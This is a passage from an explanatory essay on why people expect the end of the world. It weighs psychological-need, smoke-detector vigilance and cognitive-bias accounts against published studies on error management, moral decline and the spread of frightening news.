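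### Group loyalty

A group that expects the end can divide humanity into those who will be saved and everyone else, which gives its members a strong reason to stay among the saved. Members who give up jobs or property for the belief also show one another that they can be trusted. The belief may comfort them about the group itself. Billet told DW that thinking about the end collectively helps people cope with the fragility of their communities. Lissek adds that people with a history of trauma are reassured just by finding others as fatalistic as they are.

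The best evidence that expecting the end satisfies a psychological need is that fears of the end vary with group membership. American preppers became less afraid when their own side won an election, and liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the same advances in artificial intelligence. Reminders of death also seem to have pushed fundamentalists and non-fundamentalists in opposite directions.

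These findings help explain which danger a person fears, but not why a group would choose the end of the world as its shared belief. A flag, a diet or a creed about the past can unite people just as well, without the risk of failing on a set date. How believers respond when a dated prophecy fails is a question for the theory of cognitive dissonance, which deals with beliefs that clash with events.

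### Rewarding beliefs and selected beliefs

Even if one of these rewards is real, people need not have evolved to expect the end. Nicotine rewards smokers strongly because it acts on a brain system that evolved for other purposes. In the same way, expecting the end may be one of many things that happen to satisfy an evolved desire for status or company, without being an adaptation itself.

To show that natural selection favoured the expectation itself, a researcher would need evidence that people inherited different tendencies towards it, and that those with a stronger tendency left more descendants because of it. The case would be stronger if the tendency appeared in conditions where it would once have helped people survive or reproduce. The studies of death reminders, apocalyptic beliefs and chaos measured attitudes over minutes or at a single time, and tested none of this.

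Comfort increases people's number of descendants only if it changes their behaviour in ways that help them survive or raise children. Apocalyptic belief has often done the opposite. The Xhosa killed their cattle because they expected the dead to rise, and tens of thousands starved. The Shakers, an American sect that expected the end, may have found meaning, purpose and friendship in their community, but they practised celibacy, so it produced no children.

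People who fear death avoid cliffs, snakes and enemies, so selection should not favour a belief that removes the fear. Terror management theorists reply that unchecked terror would paralyse people. But a somewhat weaker fear would have solved that problem more simply than a whole system of beliefs about immortality.

Group loyalty is the most plausible evolved benefit of the five, since people who kept their group's trust could count on help with food and defence. But selection would have favoured a tendency to adopt whatever the group believed. A child with that tendency would come to expect the end if raised among Miller's followers, but not if raised among the Dene.

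Vail and his colleagues mainly defend a weaker claim, that some beliefs persist because people find them appealing. Cultures can keep a story for that reason without any genetic change. That is enough for the need account to explain why people hold the belief now, but it leaves open whether the story began as a comfort or as a report of something frightening.

### Ruin without renewal

The psychological need explanation is most convincing when people expect something good to follow the disaster, as they do in many secular predictions. Karl Marx expected a better society after the collapse of capitalism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Dein notes, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that recovery "must lead to a better world". The psychiatrist Steven Schlozman told Scientific American that children in his practice assumed they would survive a zombie apocalypse and looked forward to it,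 because life would be simple and they would not have to go to school.

The need account has a harder time explaining the prediction that nobody survives and nothing follows. Billet described it to DW as the belief that after a nuclear war "that's it. Everyone is dead." Such an end offers no judgement to put suffering right, no role in building a new world and no heaven. It also removes symbolic immortality, because the nation and the family disappear too. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton, whom Dein cites, noted that the dissolution of society can frighten people more than their own deaths. If the need account is right, people should find this belief unattractive and avoid it.

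Some people expect the end of the world, and the belief does not seem to comfort them. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* states that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change and less willing to have children. If the belief satisfied a need for control, it should have made them more willing to act.

Defenders of the need account have two replies. The first is that a prediction of total ruin can still give its believers company, or the status of having seen what others missed. The second is that activists who warn of ruin have a role in preventing it, though this rewards only those who think the end is avoidable.

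The other reply is that people can enjoy predictions of doom without really believing them, as Byron's readers could enjoy his poem *Darkness* without expecting the sun to go out. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) argues that this was true of many people who told pollsters they believed the Mayan prophecy. Few of them seem to have lost sleep, visited relatives or taken out large loans, which they would never have had to repay if the prophecy were true. The essay suggests that predictions of climate breakdown give some people the same pleasure.

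But the essay adds that climate scientists who predict catastrophe do not behave like people enjoying a story. They could still be wrong, since fear or a run of bad news can also lead people to conclusions they dislike. But if a forecaster takes no comfort from her forecast and would be relieved to find it wrong, a psychological need does not explain why she believes it.

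## When does it pay to raise false alarms?

A fear can keep someone alive even if it gives no comfort. The vigilance account is based on this idea, and testing that account requires a rule for how sensitive an alarm should be.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse reached such a rule by asking why doctors can often block pain, fever, cough and anxiety with drugs and do no harm, even though these responses protect the body. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls concluding that natural selection should set such defences according to signal detection theory, which electrical engineers use to separate signals from noise. He named the result after the household smoke alarm and summarised it in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). People put up with an alarm that goes off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

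### The lion and the threshold

Nesse considers a person who hears a noise that a lion might have made. Running costs 100 calories and always brings safety. Staying put when a lion is there does harm equal to 10,000 calories. Call the cost of running C, the harm H, and the probability that the noise came from a lion p. Running costs C whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs H if there is a lion and nothing if there is not, which comes to p × H on average. Running is cheaper when C is less than p × H, so the person should run whenever

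p > C / H.

Here C / H is 100 / 10,000, so she should run from any noise with more than a 1 percent chance of coming from a lion.

Nesse adds that 99 percent of the responses will then be false alarms. That is true only of noises at the 1 percent threshold. A person who runs from a rustle with a 1 percent chance of being a lion also runs from a roar, which almost certainly comes from one. The share of false alarms depends on the average probability across all the noises that make her run. If that average is 20 percent, 80 percent of her escapes are unnecessary.

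Nesse's earlier and longer article, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, is more careful. He describes an impala that flees once the chance of a predator reaches one in a thousand, and says that 999 of every 1,000 flights "at this response threshold" will be false alarms. He then calculates the share of false alarms among all responses. He assumes that noises from predators are louder on average than harmless ones, but that the two kinds overlap. He measures the gap between the averages in standard deviations, which describe how widely the loudness of each kind varies.

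| Harm of ignoring a predator, relative to the cost of fleeing | Share of noises that predators make | Gap between the two kinds of noise | False alarms among all flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 2 standard deviations | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 standard deviations | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 2 standard deviations | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 4 standard deviations | 65% |

When failing to flee a predator would do 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing, the impala flees from almost every noise it hears. If predators make half of the noises, about half of its flights are still justified. False alarms predominate when danger is rare, and they become less common when the animal can more easily tell predators' noises from harmless ones. Nesse found no measurements of how much real signs of danger overlap with harmless ones, so his figures illustrate the principle, but we can't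 use them to estimate how often people's fears are mistaken.

### Responses that do not help

The lion example assumes that running always works. In a short contribution to a collection of proposed scientific laws, *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse drops that assumption. A defence is worth its cost when the cost is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If the response prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the rule becomes

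p > C / (e × H).

If running prevents half the harm a lion would do, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. If it prevents a tenth, the threshold is 10 percent. If it prevents none, even a person who is certain the lion is there gains nothing by running.

A woman who lives on a low coast feels a strong earthquake. A tsunami might follow, and she can walk up a hill and wait there for two hours, as the people of Simeulue, an island off Sumatra, have a tradition of doing. If she can expect to live another forty years, she would lose about 230,000 waking hours by drowning. The walk is worth the time if the chance of a wave that would drown her is more than about 1 in 115,000. If strong earthquakes come twice a year and such a wave comes once a century, 199 of every 200 climbs will turn out to have been unnecessary. Together they take about 400 hours, far less than the time she would lose by drowning.

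By contrast, selling a house because a preacher has named the day the world will end prevents none of the harm, since the money would be destroyed along with the house. So e is zero, and the rule never justifies the sale, however convinced the seller is. If the preacher is wrong, the seller has lost his home. He might still sell to enjoy the money while he can, or to pay for spreading the warning, as some of Harold Camping's followers did with their savings.

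A believer could reply that giving up the house affects whether God will save him. That makes the response effective again, but it also makes the harm infinite. Nesse compares his principle to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God's existence because they could gain everything and lose almost nothing. But dividing any cost by an infinite harm gives a threshold of zero. The man would then have to obey every prophet who had any chance of being right, including two who demanded opposite things, so the rule can guide him only if the harm is finite.

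The same reasoning applies to prevention, such as the spending of 10 percent of GDP that Billet asked about in a survey. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country thirty years of income. Spending a tenth of one year's income on prevention is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 300. A high probability alone does not justify the spending, because someone who thinks the catastrophe is certain and unstoppable has no reason to pay for prevention.

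For responses that can vary in strength, such as fever, Nesse has a second rule. The body should increase the response until a further increase would do more harm than it prevents. Preppers face the same choice when they decide how much to prepare. A week's supply of water is cheap and helps in many emergencies, while a bunker stocked for ten years is very expensive and helps only in a disaster severe enough to require it but not so severe that it destroys the bunker.

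### Dangers that do not pass

Nesse's rule treats each alarm as a single decision with a fixed penalty, but an animal that flees still has to find food later. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, model an animal that loses one unit of energy at every step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its energy runs out, and it must store ten units before it can breed. As the chance of a predator at each step rises from 5 to 20 percent, the animal does best to require stronger evidence before it flees, whereas the standard theory predicts that it should flee more readily where predators are more common.

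This happens because an animal that hides still has to feed later. If the danger will be just as great then, the animal has used up energy without becoming any safer. If the danger is likely to pass soon, the animal should wait, and the usual advice applies again. Trimmer's team also found that the usual advice holds if hiding does not use up reserves.

People who expect a lasting danger face a similar problem. A farmer who abandoned his fields at every rumour of war would starve, even if some of the rumours were true. A family can leave home during a flood, because floods go down, but it cannot shelter for forty years from the possibility of nuclear war. The smoke detector principle therefore supports brief, easy responses much better than it supports giving up a job or a home. It does not justify many of the large sacrifices people have made because they expected the world to end.

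### Biased action and biased belief

Error management theory applies the same reasoning to human judgement. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced it in 2000, and Haselton later developed it with Daniel Nettle. The theory holds that if one kind of mistake repeatedly did our ancestors more harm than the opposite mistake, natural selection favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. *The evolution of error*, by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, gives the example that people sometimes take sticks for snakes but rarely take snakes for sticks. People also judge that an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does, which gives them time to get out of the way.

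Error management theory predicts optimism rather than fear when missing an opportunity does more harm than trying and failing. Haselton and Buss first used it to explain why men overestimate women's sexual interest. To derive an exaggerated fear of the world's end from the theory, we would need to know that underestimating such dangers harmed our ancestors more than overestimating them. Johnson and his colleagues expect biases almost everywhere, because two opposite errors practically never do equal harm. That makes it easy to explain any bias after observing it.

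Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson raised a more basic objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). They argue that when one kind of error is worse than the other, people have a reason to act cautiously, but they don't need a mistaken belief to do so. A person can run from a noise that she correctly believes is almost certainly the wind.

They show this with a calculation in which z is the loss from the worse error divided by the loss from the other. A person who weighs losses accurately should take precautions when the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + z). That threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, 33 percent if one is twice as bad, and 9 percent if it is ten times as bad. Most of the drop comes from small inequalities, so an error need not be catastrophic to change behaviour a great deal. The formula agrees with Nesse's. Running when there is no lion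 wastes 100 calories, and staying put when there is one loses 9,900 more than running would have, so z is 99 and the threshold is again 1 percent.

*The Evolution of Misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) gives the example of people who look before they cross a road even when they are nearly sure that no car is coming. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, so that either mistake would kill them, they would bet that the road was clear. They look because looking takes a second and a collision could kill them, and they have no false belief about the traffic.

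This matters here because expecting the end of the world is a belief. Cautious action can explain why someone keeps water in the cellar, but not why more than a quarter of Billet's respondents said that the world would end within their lifetime, since a wrong answer to a survey does no harm, whether it is yes or no. We also can't infer what someone believes from the water she stores. She may think a disaster is likely, or she may think it is unlikely but would be much worse than her neighbours expect.

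McKay and Efferson complain that Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by defining belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." By that definition, everyone who looks before crossing a road believes a car is coming.

Natural selection could favour biased beliefs, but only if something prevented accurate ones. Someone who knew exactly when a falling rock would land could step aside early and would never move unnecessarily. Accurate belief combined with cautious action therefore does at least as well as biased belief. But if the brain cannot estimate the time accurately, guessing too early is better than guessing too late.

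Johnson and his colleagues, including Haselton, reply that such limits are common. People rarely know how likely or how harmful their possible mistakes are, and working this out takes effort and introduces errors. A built-in bias might have used less of the brain's energy, worked faster, or evolved more easily from existing abilities. Evolution also proceeds by small steps that each have to help, so it may stop at a useful bias if the steps towards a more accurate system would have been harmful.

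The reply is plausible for snakes, where half a second may matter. It is less convincing for the end of the world, which people can think about for years. It also shows only that selection could have produced false beliefs, and evidence that it did is hard to get. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people searching for fruit on a computer guessed as if finds came in streaks. The finds were random, and both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty. The participants seem to have believed in streaks, but they may have guessed that way without believing it, since no way of guessing could have earned more than any other.

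McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolved because they were useful. They considered several candidates, including delusions and religious beliefs, but accepted only positive illusions, which are people's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects. If they are right, the best example of a useful false belief makes people expect a better future than the evidence supports.

In *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, Fox (2024) agrees that people may inherit biases in perception and in bodily reactions. For example, people see an approaching spider as moving faster than a rubber ball. But he argues that when people judge something they cannot properly perceive, such as whether a man is honest, they learn how much evidence to demand. Error management theorists hold that women evolved to doubt men's intentions to commit. Fox points out that neither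 women past menopause nor women who strongly want a committed relationship show this doubt. He thinks these women have weighed the consequences of a mistake in their own lives.

An inherited tendency that responds to circumstances could produce the same pattern, and Fox concedes that his own theory also lacks direct genetic or neurological evidence. Still, nobody can perceive the end of the world in advance. If Fox is right, people learn from parents, preachers and news how much evidence to require before expecting it, and two communities with the same inherited psychology could require very different amounts.

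### When does a bias lead people away from the truth?

Even if people have an inherited bias towards seeing danger, experience may correct it. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr built a model to find out when it would. In the model, the world is either safe or dangerous. Each person receives a signal about which it is and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She thinks her signals are right with a certain probability, but doesn't know that a bias makes her see danger signals too often when the world is safe.

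A person's belief in danger rises, on average, when she sees danger signals more often than she expects. Suppose the world is safe and she thinks her signals are right 60 percent of the time. Without a bias, she would see danger signals 40 percent of the time. If a bias adds 20 percentage points, she sees them 60 percent of the time, which is as often as she would expect if danger were certain. Her belief therefore tends to move towards danger, whatever she believed before.

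Now suppose she thinks her signals are right 90 percent of the time, and the bias adds 10 points, so she sees danger signals 20 percent of the time instead of 10. That is more than she expects only if she thinks the probability of danger is below one in eight. If she starts with a higher estimate, the signals tend to lower it despite the bias. In general, if she thinks her signals are right with probability q and the bias adds a, her estimate tends to rise only when it is below a / (2q − 1).

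Efferson and his colleagues conclude that only a strong bias can consistently drive beliefs the wrong way. They call 10 points the largest bias possible in the second case, but their definition allows up to 90, and a bias of 80 points would mislead a person whatever she had believed before. Their conclusion still holds, because someone with that bias would see danger nine times in ten when there was none. The result suggests that inherited bias has most influence where people think their evidence is poor. Signs of the end of the world are usually vague, so even a modest bias could mislead people about them.

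The researchers then tested the effect of unequal costs with 670 people at the University of Zurich, who made 3,365 guesses. In each round, one participant secretly rolled a die that set the state to "red" with probability one third and "blue" with probability two thirds. Each of the others guessed the colour after receiving a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time. In some sessions, a right guess earned three Swiss francs and a wrong one lost three. In others, the stakes doubled when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as guessing red by mistake.

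Participants guessed red 16.9 percent of the time with equal stakes and 58.8 percent of the time with unequal stakes, so with unequal stakes they were wrong more often when the state was blue. This increase does not require a biased belief. With equal stakes, someone who calculated perfectly and decided alone would never guess red, because even after a red signal the probability of red is only 43 percent. With unequal stakes, red is the better guess whenever its probability is above 33 percent, so the same person would guess red after every red signal, which is about 47 percent of the time. Participants guessed red more often than this person would in both conditions, but their increase of 42 percentage points was close to the 47 expected from accurate calculation.

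The experiment also tried to trigger a bias that some theorists think helps explain belief in gods, a tendency to suspect that unseen agents are behind events. In some sessions the instructions for the red state said "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" instead of "your income rises" or "falls". If people had this bias, the wording should have made them guess red more often. It had no detectable effect, whether stakes were equal or unequal. The researchers admit that the wording may have been too weak to trigger the bias, though they note that a 2019 study of agency detection in threatening situations also failed to find it. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. The result does not support the idea that people expect a divine judgement because they are too quick to detect agents, but it does not refute it.

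Some participants could see others' earlier guesses, which had no reliable effect on how often people guessed red on average. But when the unequal stakes balanced the odds against red, seeing earlier guesses made guesses within each group more alike, and some groups settled mostly on red while others settled on blue. Neighbouring groups with the same information can therefore end up with different alarms, depending on who guessed first.

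### From predators to the end of the world

Haselton and Nettle argue that selection can produce a bias only if there is a "recurrent cost asymmetry" over evolutionary time. Predators easily meet this condition, since lions attacked people repeatedly and those who ran in time had more children than those who did not. Local disasters such as floods, fires, famines and raids can meet it too. They killed some people and spared others, so a tendency that helped people survive them could spread.

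However, disasters must be frequent enough for false alarms to be worthwhile. Suppose nervous people lose a thousandth of their offspring every generation because they flee needlessly and miss meals, while a great flood kills a tenth of calm people and no nervous ones. Nervous people then leave more descendants only if such floods happen more than about once in a hundred generations, or roughly every 2,500 years. If floods are rarer, selection favours calm people, even though a flood will eventually come.

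Extinction cannot meet the condition. It kills nervous and calm people alike, so no one survives to pass on a better sense of when it is coming. Until it happens, anyone who spends effort guarding against it has slightly fewer descendants. In principle, selection could act between species if those whose members took alarm outlasted the others. But the alarm would have to lead to action that saved the species, and our distant ancestors could not, for example, have deflected an asteroid.

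Trimmer's team added a constant risk of death that the animal could not avoid by any behaviour, giving disease and asteroid strikes as examples. In their model, the animal can reduce this risk only by reaching breeding size sooner. An unavoidable catastrophe therefore gives it a reason to keep eating and breed early rather than hide.

People might still expect the end of the world because of an alarm that evolved for smaller dangers. A flood that filled a valley could have ended the world its inhabitants knew, and people might later feel the same fear about a story in which the whole Earth is destroyed. But an alarm that evolved for one kind of danger may respond badly to another. Nesse notes that many people with a phobia of snakes live in cities where they almost never see one. People may likewise react strongly to signs that once meant danger nearby, such as a darkened sky or strangers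 gathering in arms, regardless of how great the threat to humanity is. They may react too little to a missile in its silo or a dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer, which make no noise and have no smell. So we can't assume from natural selection that our fear of extinction is too strong rather than too weak.

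## Why do warnings of doom spread even when they are false?

If the bias account is right, mental shortcuts and the way stories spread can make people expect the end of the world without any evolved alarm. A small error in each person's judgment can still become large across a population, because a frightening story may have a slight advantage over other stories each time someone chooses what to pass on.

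### Judging danger by examples

People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works well when the examples they remember are representative, but misleads when they aren't. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide killed about twice as many people.

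Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers had reported. People's errors correlated with the papers' selective reporting at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The newspapers may have caused the errors, or editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

People judge a danger partly by how easily examples of it come to mind, a tendency called availability. Films, novels and sermons supply detailed scenes of the world ending, which can come to mind as easily as real events and may make people overrate the danger. Having no memory of such an event may make them underrate it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a person watches and hears.

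People also see patterns in unrelated events. Scientific American's *Why We're Suckers for Stories of the Apocalypse* (2011) quotes the journalist Michael Moyer, who traces belief in an apocalypse partly to "our pattern-seeking nature". A long list of signs makes patterns easy to find. Suppose a preacher teaches forty signs of the end, such as wars, earthquakes and eclipses, each with a one in ten chance of occurring in any year. Even if the signs are unrelated, his listeners will see at least three of them in about 78 percent of years.

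A tendency to suspect unseen agents behind events would also lead people to see a drought as a judgement, but Efferson's experiment in Zurich found no sign of this tendency.

### The sense that morals are declining

Preachers of the end often point to the wickedness of the age, and their listeners tend to agree. The Roman historian Livy made the same complaint some 2,000 years ago. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions about whether other people's morals had changed, which pollsters asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. Most respondents said that morals had declined on 84 percent of the questions. The figure was 86 percent for 58 such questions asked of 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

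Mastroianni and Gilbert then checked whether the decline was real. They found 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether anyone had mugged the respondents in the past year or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Pollsters had asked each question at least twice, ten or more years apart, and the surveys had about 4.5 million respondents in total. The answers barely changed over time. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in them.

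Their explanation combines two biases. People hear mostly bad things about strangers, partly because the news concentrates on bad behaviour, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If so, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know, because they hear more good things about them, and when they judge times before they were born, because they have no memories of them.

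Both predictions held. Participants thought that people in general had become less "kind, honest, nice, and good" between 2005 and 2020, but that the individuals they had known throughout that time had improved. In another study, 387 people rated the public of various years on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.05 for the public forty years before the participant's birth and 5.13 for the year of birth. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned twenty and 4.27 for 2021. Mastroianni and Gilbert say these results make their explanation viable but do not prove it.

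*Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the claim that morals have held steady. Most of the repeated survey questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. One of the few that go back to the 1970s shows the share of Americans who trust other people falling from about 45 to about 30 percent. Mastroianni and Gilbert rely on the share of variation in answers that change over time explains, which can hide such a fall. People's answers to a yes-or-no question differ so much in any year that a steady drop of 15 points accounts for only about 0.8 percent of the variation. Mastroianni and Gilbert's average of 0.3 percent is compatible with shifts of about nine points.

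The essay also proposes that people judge each year by the standards they learned as children. An American born in 1940 saw church membership fall from 75 to 50 percent and premarital sex become normal. That person may be right that the country now does worse by the standards of 1940. This idea explains answers about "moral values" well, but it fits less well with Mastroianni and Gilbert's own studies, which asked about kindness and honesty.

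*Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on a survey-data blog, questions Mastroianni and Gilbert's claim that Americans have complained at a constant rate. Their 177 cases include more than 70 different questions, and a model that ignores the differences between questions can miss a trend. When pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how satisfied they were with the country's morals and ethics, the answers became clearly more negative over time, but answers to another repeated question showed no clear trend.

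The belief that morals are declining, even if it is an illusion, is too common to explain by itself why some people expect the end of the world. Most people say that morals are getting worse, but far fewer expect the world to end in their lifetime. The belief probably makes a sermon about the last days more plausible to people who already have some other reason to listen.

### Why people believe and repeat warnings

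To spread, a story also needs people who believe it. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, tested whether people believe warnings of hazards more readily than claims of benefits. They wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. For example, one version might give the percentage of people harmed in some activity, and the other the percentage who enjoy it safely. Each of 202 unpaid American volunteers saw one version of each fact and rated how true it seemed, from 1 to 7. The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34.

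A repeat of the study with 977 people gave means of 4.59 and 4.16. The researchers report differences of 0.55 and 0.58 standard deviations, but their own means and standard deviations give about 0.48 in both studies. The effect is moderate by either calculation. It was slightly stronger among people who thought the world was dangerous.

The team then looked for the same bias towards hazards in urban legends and supernatural beliefs. Coders who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each of 220 popular urban legends described a hazard, a benefit or both. They found hazards in 78 percent of their judgements and benefits in 24 percent. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 societies, the figures were 62 and 42 percent. If people held supernatural beliefs mainly for comfort, benefits would probably have been more common than hazards, so this result also counts against the need account. However,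 the sample contains few beliefs about the end of the world. Assistants searched the category that covers them only when broader categories had not yielded five beliefs for a society.

Fessler and colleagues explain their result with the smoke detector principle, but their experiments do not test whether natural selection produced the bias. Readers may simply assume that someone who mentions a risk has a reason to do so.

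People also see those who warn of danger as more competent. In the first of five studies in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), 111 Americans compared pairs of nearly identical texts and chose the more competent author. In a pair about a trek through the Amazon, 73 percent chose the author who mentioned leeches that cause burns over the one who didn't. Most also chose the author who included a warning when the texts described a computer program (68.5 percent) or a recipe (55.9 percent).

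Boyer and Parren compared these figures with the one third they would expect if people picked at random among the two authors and "don't know". Hardly anyone picked "don't know", so one half is a fairer benchmark. By that benchmark, the result for the recipe could be due to chance, but the other two results are much too strong for that.

In the second study, one author warned of a danger and the other mentioned a drawback that was not dangerous. Most people still preferred the author who warned, so bad news alone does not explain the preference. In the fourth study, 69 people read the texts one after the other, and those who read the warning first found it no more useful than a neutral text (5.4 against 5.5 out of 7). Readers found the warning more useful only when they could compare it with a text that had left the danger out. In the last study, 68 people rated authors who warned as more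 competent but less pleasant.

All these dangers were small and believable. Boyer and Parren avoided outlandish claims because they thought many participants would reject them, and they expect the effect to hold for graver threats only if people believe the story. By their reasoning, the effect would help a preacher who names the day of the Rapture only if listeners found the prediction believable.

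A story's small advantage can grow with each retelling. If a frightening story is 10 percent more likely than a calm one to survive each retelling, it will be nearly seven times as common after twenty retellings. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story along 92 chains of four people and found that bad events survived better than good ones.

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) found that stories passed along chains of three people survived better when they contained a threat than when they were neutral. But when he asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the same stories online, the threat made no reliable difference, though they did prefer negative stories to neutral ones. He suggests that such preferences matter more when people have to remember and rewrite a story than when they only have to click to share it.

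### What prophets and publishers gain

Audiences only partly explain why warnings spread, because people also have their own reasons for posting them. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, argues that people post about threats partly to look alert or competent. They may also want to show loyalty to a group or earn money from the attention. He cites a study of the BBC's website in which readers most often read about accidents and disasters but most often shared articles about social welfare, science and technology. The stories that frighten people can differ from the ones they want to be seen sharing.

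Boyer and Parren speculate that people who give false warnings may keep their good reputation because listeners seldom test a warning. Someone who hears that a berry is poisonous does not eat it to find out. An undated prediction of the end also protects the person who makes it, because there is no date by which it has clearly failed. Joshua Mhlakela gave up that protection when he named two days in September, which made him famous but left him plainly wrong once they had passed.

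Predicting doom can be very profitable, as the sales of *The Late Great Planet Earth* show, but the people who profit from it need not be dishonest. If a thousand preachers all say what they believe, the public will hear most about the few whose message sells.

News publishers have a similar incentive. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and about 579 million posts on Facebook and Twitter. Users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that news organisations posted almost twice as much negative content as positive, while individual users tended to post more positive content.

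Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, found almost the opposite. They classed only about 12.6 percent of 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries as negative. Those posts received about 15 percent fewer reactions and 13 percent fewer comments than the rest, with no clear difference in shares. The rest included neutral posts, which helps explain why negative posts look so rare. The findings on engagement may differ because users who share links choose from everything on a site, whereas Talaga and colleagues measured responses to posts that editors had already selected.

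Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, studied 97,234 TikTok videos about food, using an AI model to pick out those that stirred up unnecessary fear. The frightening videos got 62 percent fewer views than the others, but viewers shared them 1.7 to 2.1 times as often per view, and their comments took about 1.6 times as long to reach half their final number. Replies included more corrections and more attempts to raise the alarm further. Human annotators rejected 28 to 36 percent of the videos the model picked out, so the true differences are probably larger.

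Predictions of the end may likewise persist in small audiences instead of spreading through a whole population. Those audiences could reinforce the fear. *Peer threat evaluations shape one's own threat perceptions* (2025) reports experiments in which other people's judgements of what was threatening changed participants' own judgements and feelings. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes an economic model in which a social network that maximises engagement pushes its users into like-minded groups, where misinformation spreads more.

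### Errors that hide danger

Other errors make people fear too little. Disaster researchers use the term "normalcy bias" for the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, even after a warning. On 11 September 2001, many people in the World Trade Center made phone calls or gathered their belongings before they headed for the stairs. If people had a mental alarm that went off too readily, we would expect them to have left immediately.

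Optimism bias concerns a person's own prospects. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) lists it among the biases that make people underestimate how vulnerable they are, especially in uncertain or emotional situations. Someone can therefore believe the world is in great danger without expecting to suffer much, like the children who told Steven Schlozman they looked forward to a zombie apocalypse.

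People are also insensitive to scale. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He thinks something similar happens with human deaths when the number far exceeds the 60 million of the Second World War. Extinction seems to trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

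Events without precedent are especially easy to neglect. People refuse flood insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily. A 1962 study that Yudkowsky quotes called the inhabitants of flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience," because they prepared for nothing larger than the biggest flood they remembered. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger. People then take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does more damage.

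The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener extends this to rare global catastrophes in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). In the "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that has never happened and might happen only once. People have no example to recall, and the number of possible deaths numbs them. The threat of punishment also fails to deter, because a large enough disaster may leave no court to impose it. The public often worries more than experts about familiar risks, but Wiener expects the reverse for these rare catastrophes.

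Political incentives add to the neglect. A government that spends money to prevent a catastrophe has nothing to show voters afterwards, because they never see what it prevented.

### Is the fear too strong or too weak overall?

We can measure the net error only for one hazard at a time, and only where we have an estimate of the danger that does not rely on people's impressions. Because death statistics existed, the 1978 study could show that people overrated accidents relative to disease. Astronomers can count asteroids and date craters, so we could also check whether someone's fear of an impact is too high or too low. We have no such count for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so the best available comparison is with the judgement of experts, who are open to some of the same biases.

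Adding up the biases would not give a general answer either, because even one bias can work in both directions. Availability can raise the fear of a danger people saw in a film last night and lower the fear of one that nobody has filmed. The error can also change direction for a single hazard, as when a town panics after a flood and stops buying insurance ten years later. The experiments also measured responses to leeches, birds and recipes, and nobody knows how strongly the same biases affect beliefs about human extinction.

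Fear is even harder to compare with actual risk when a survey asks only whether the world will end. A respondent who expects nuclear war may be overestimating a real risk, and we could argue about how much, but one who says only that the end is near has not named a hazard to compare her fear with.

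## How can vigilance be told from bias, and what do believers do when the date passes?

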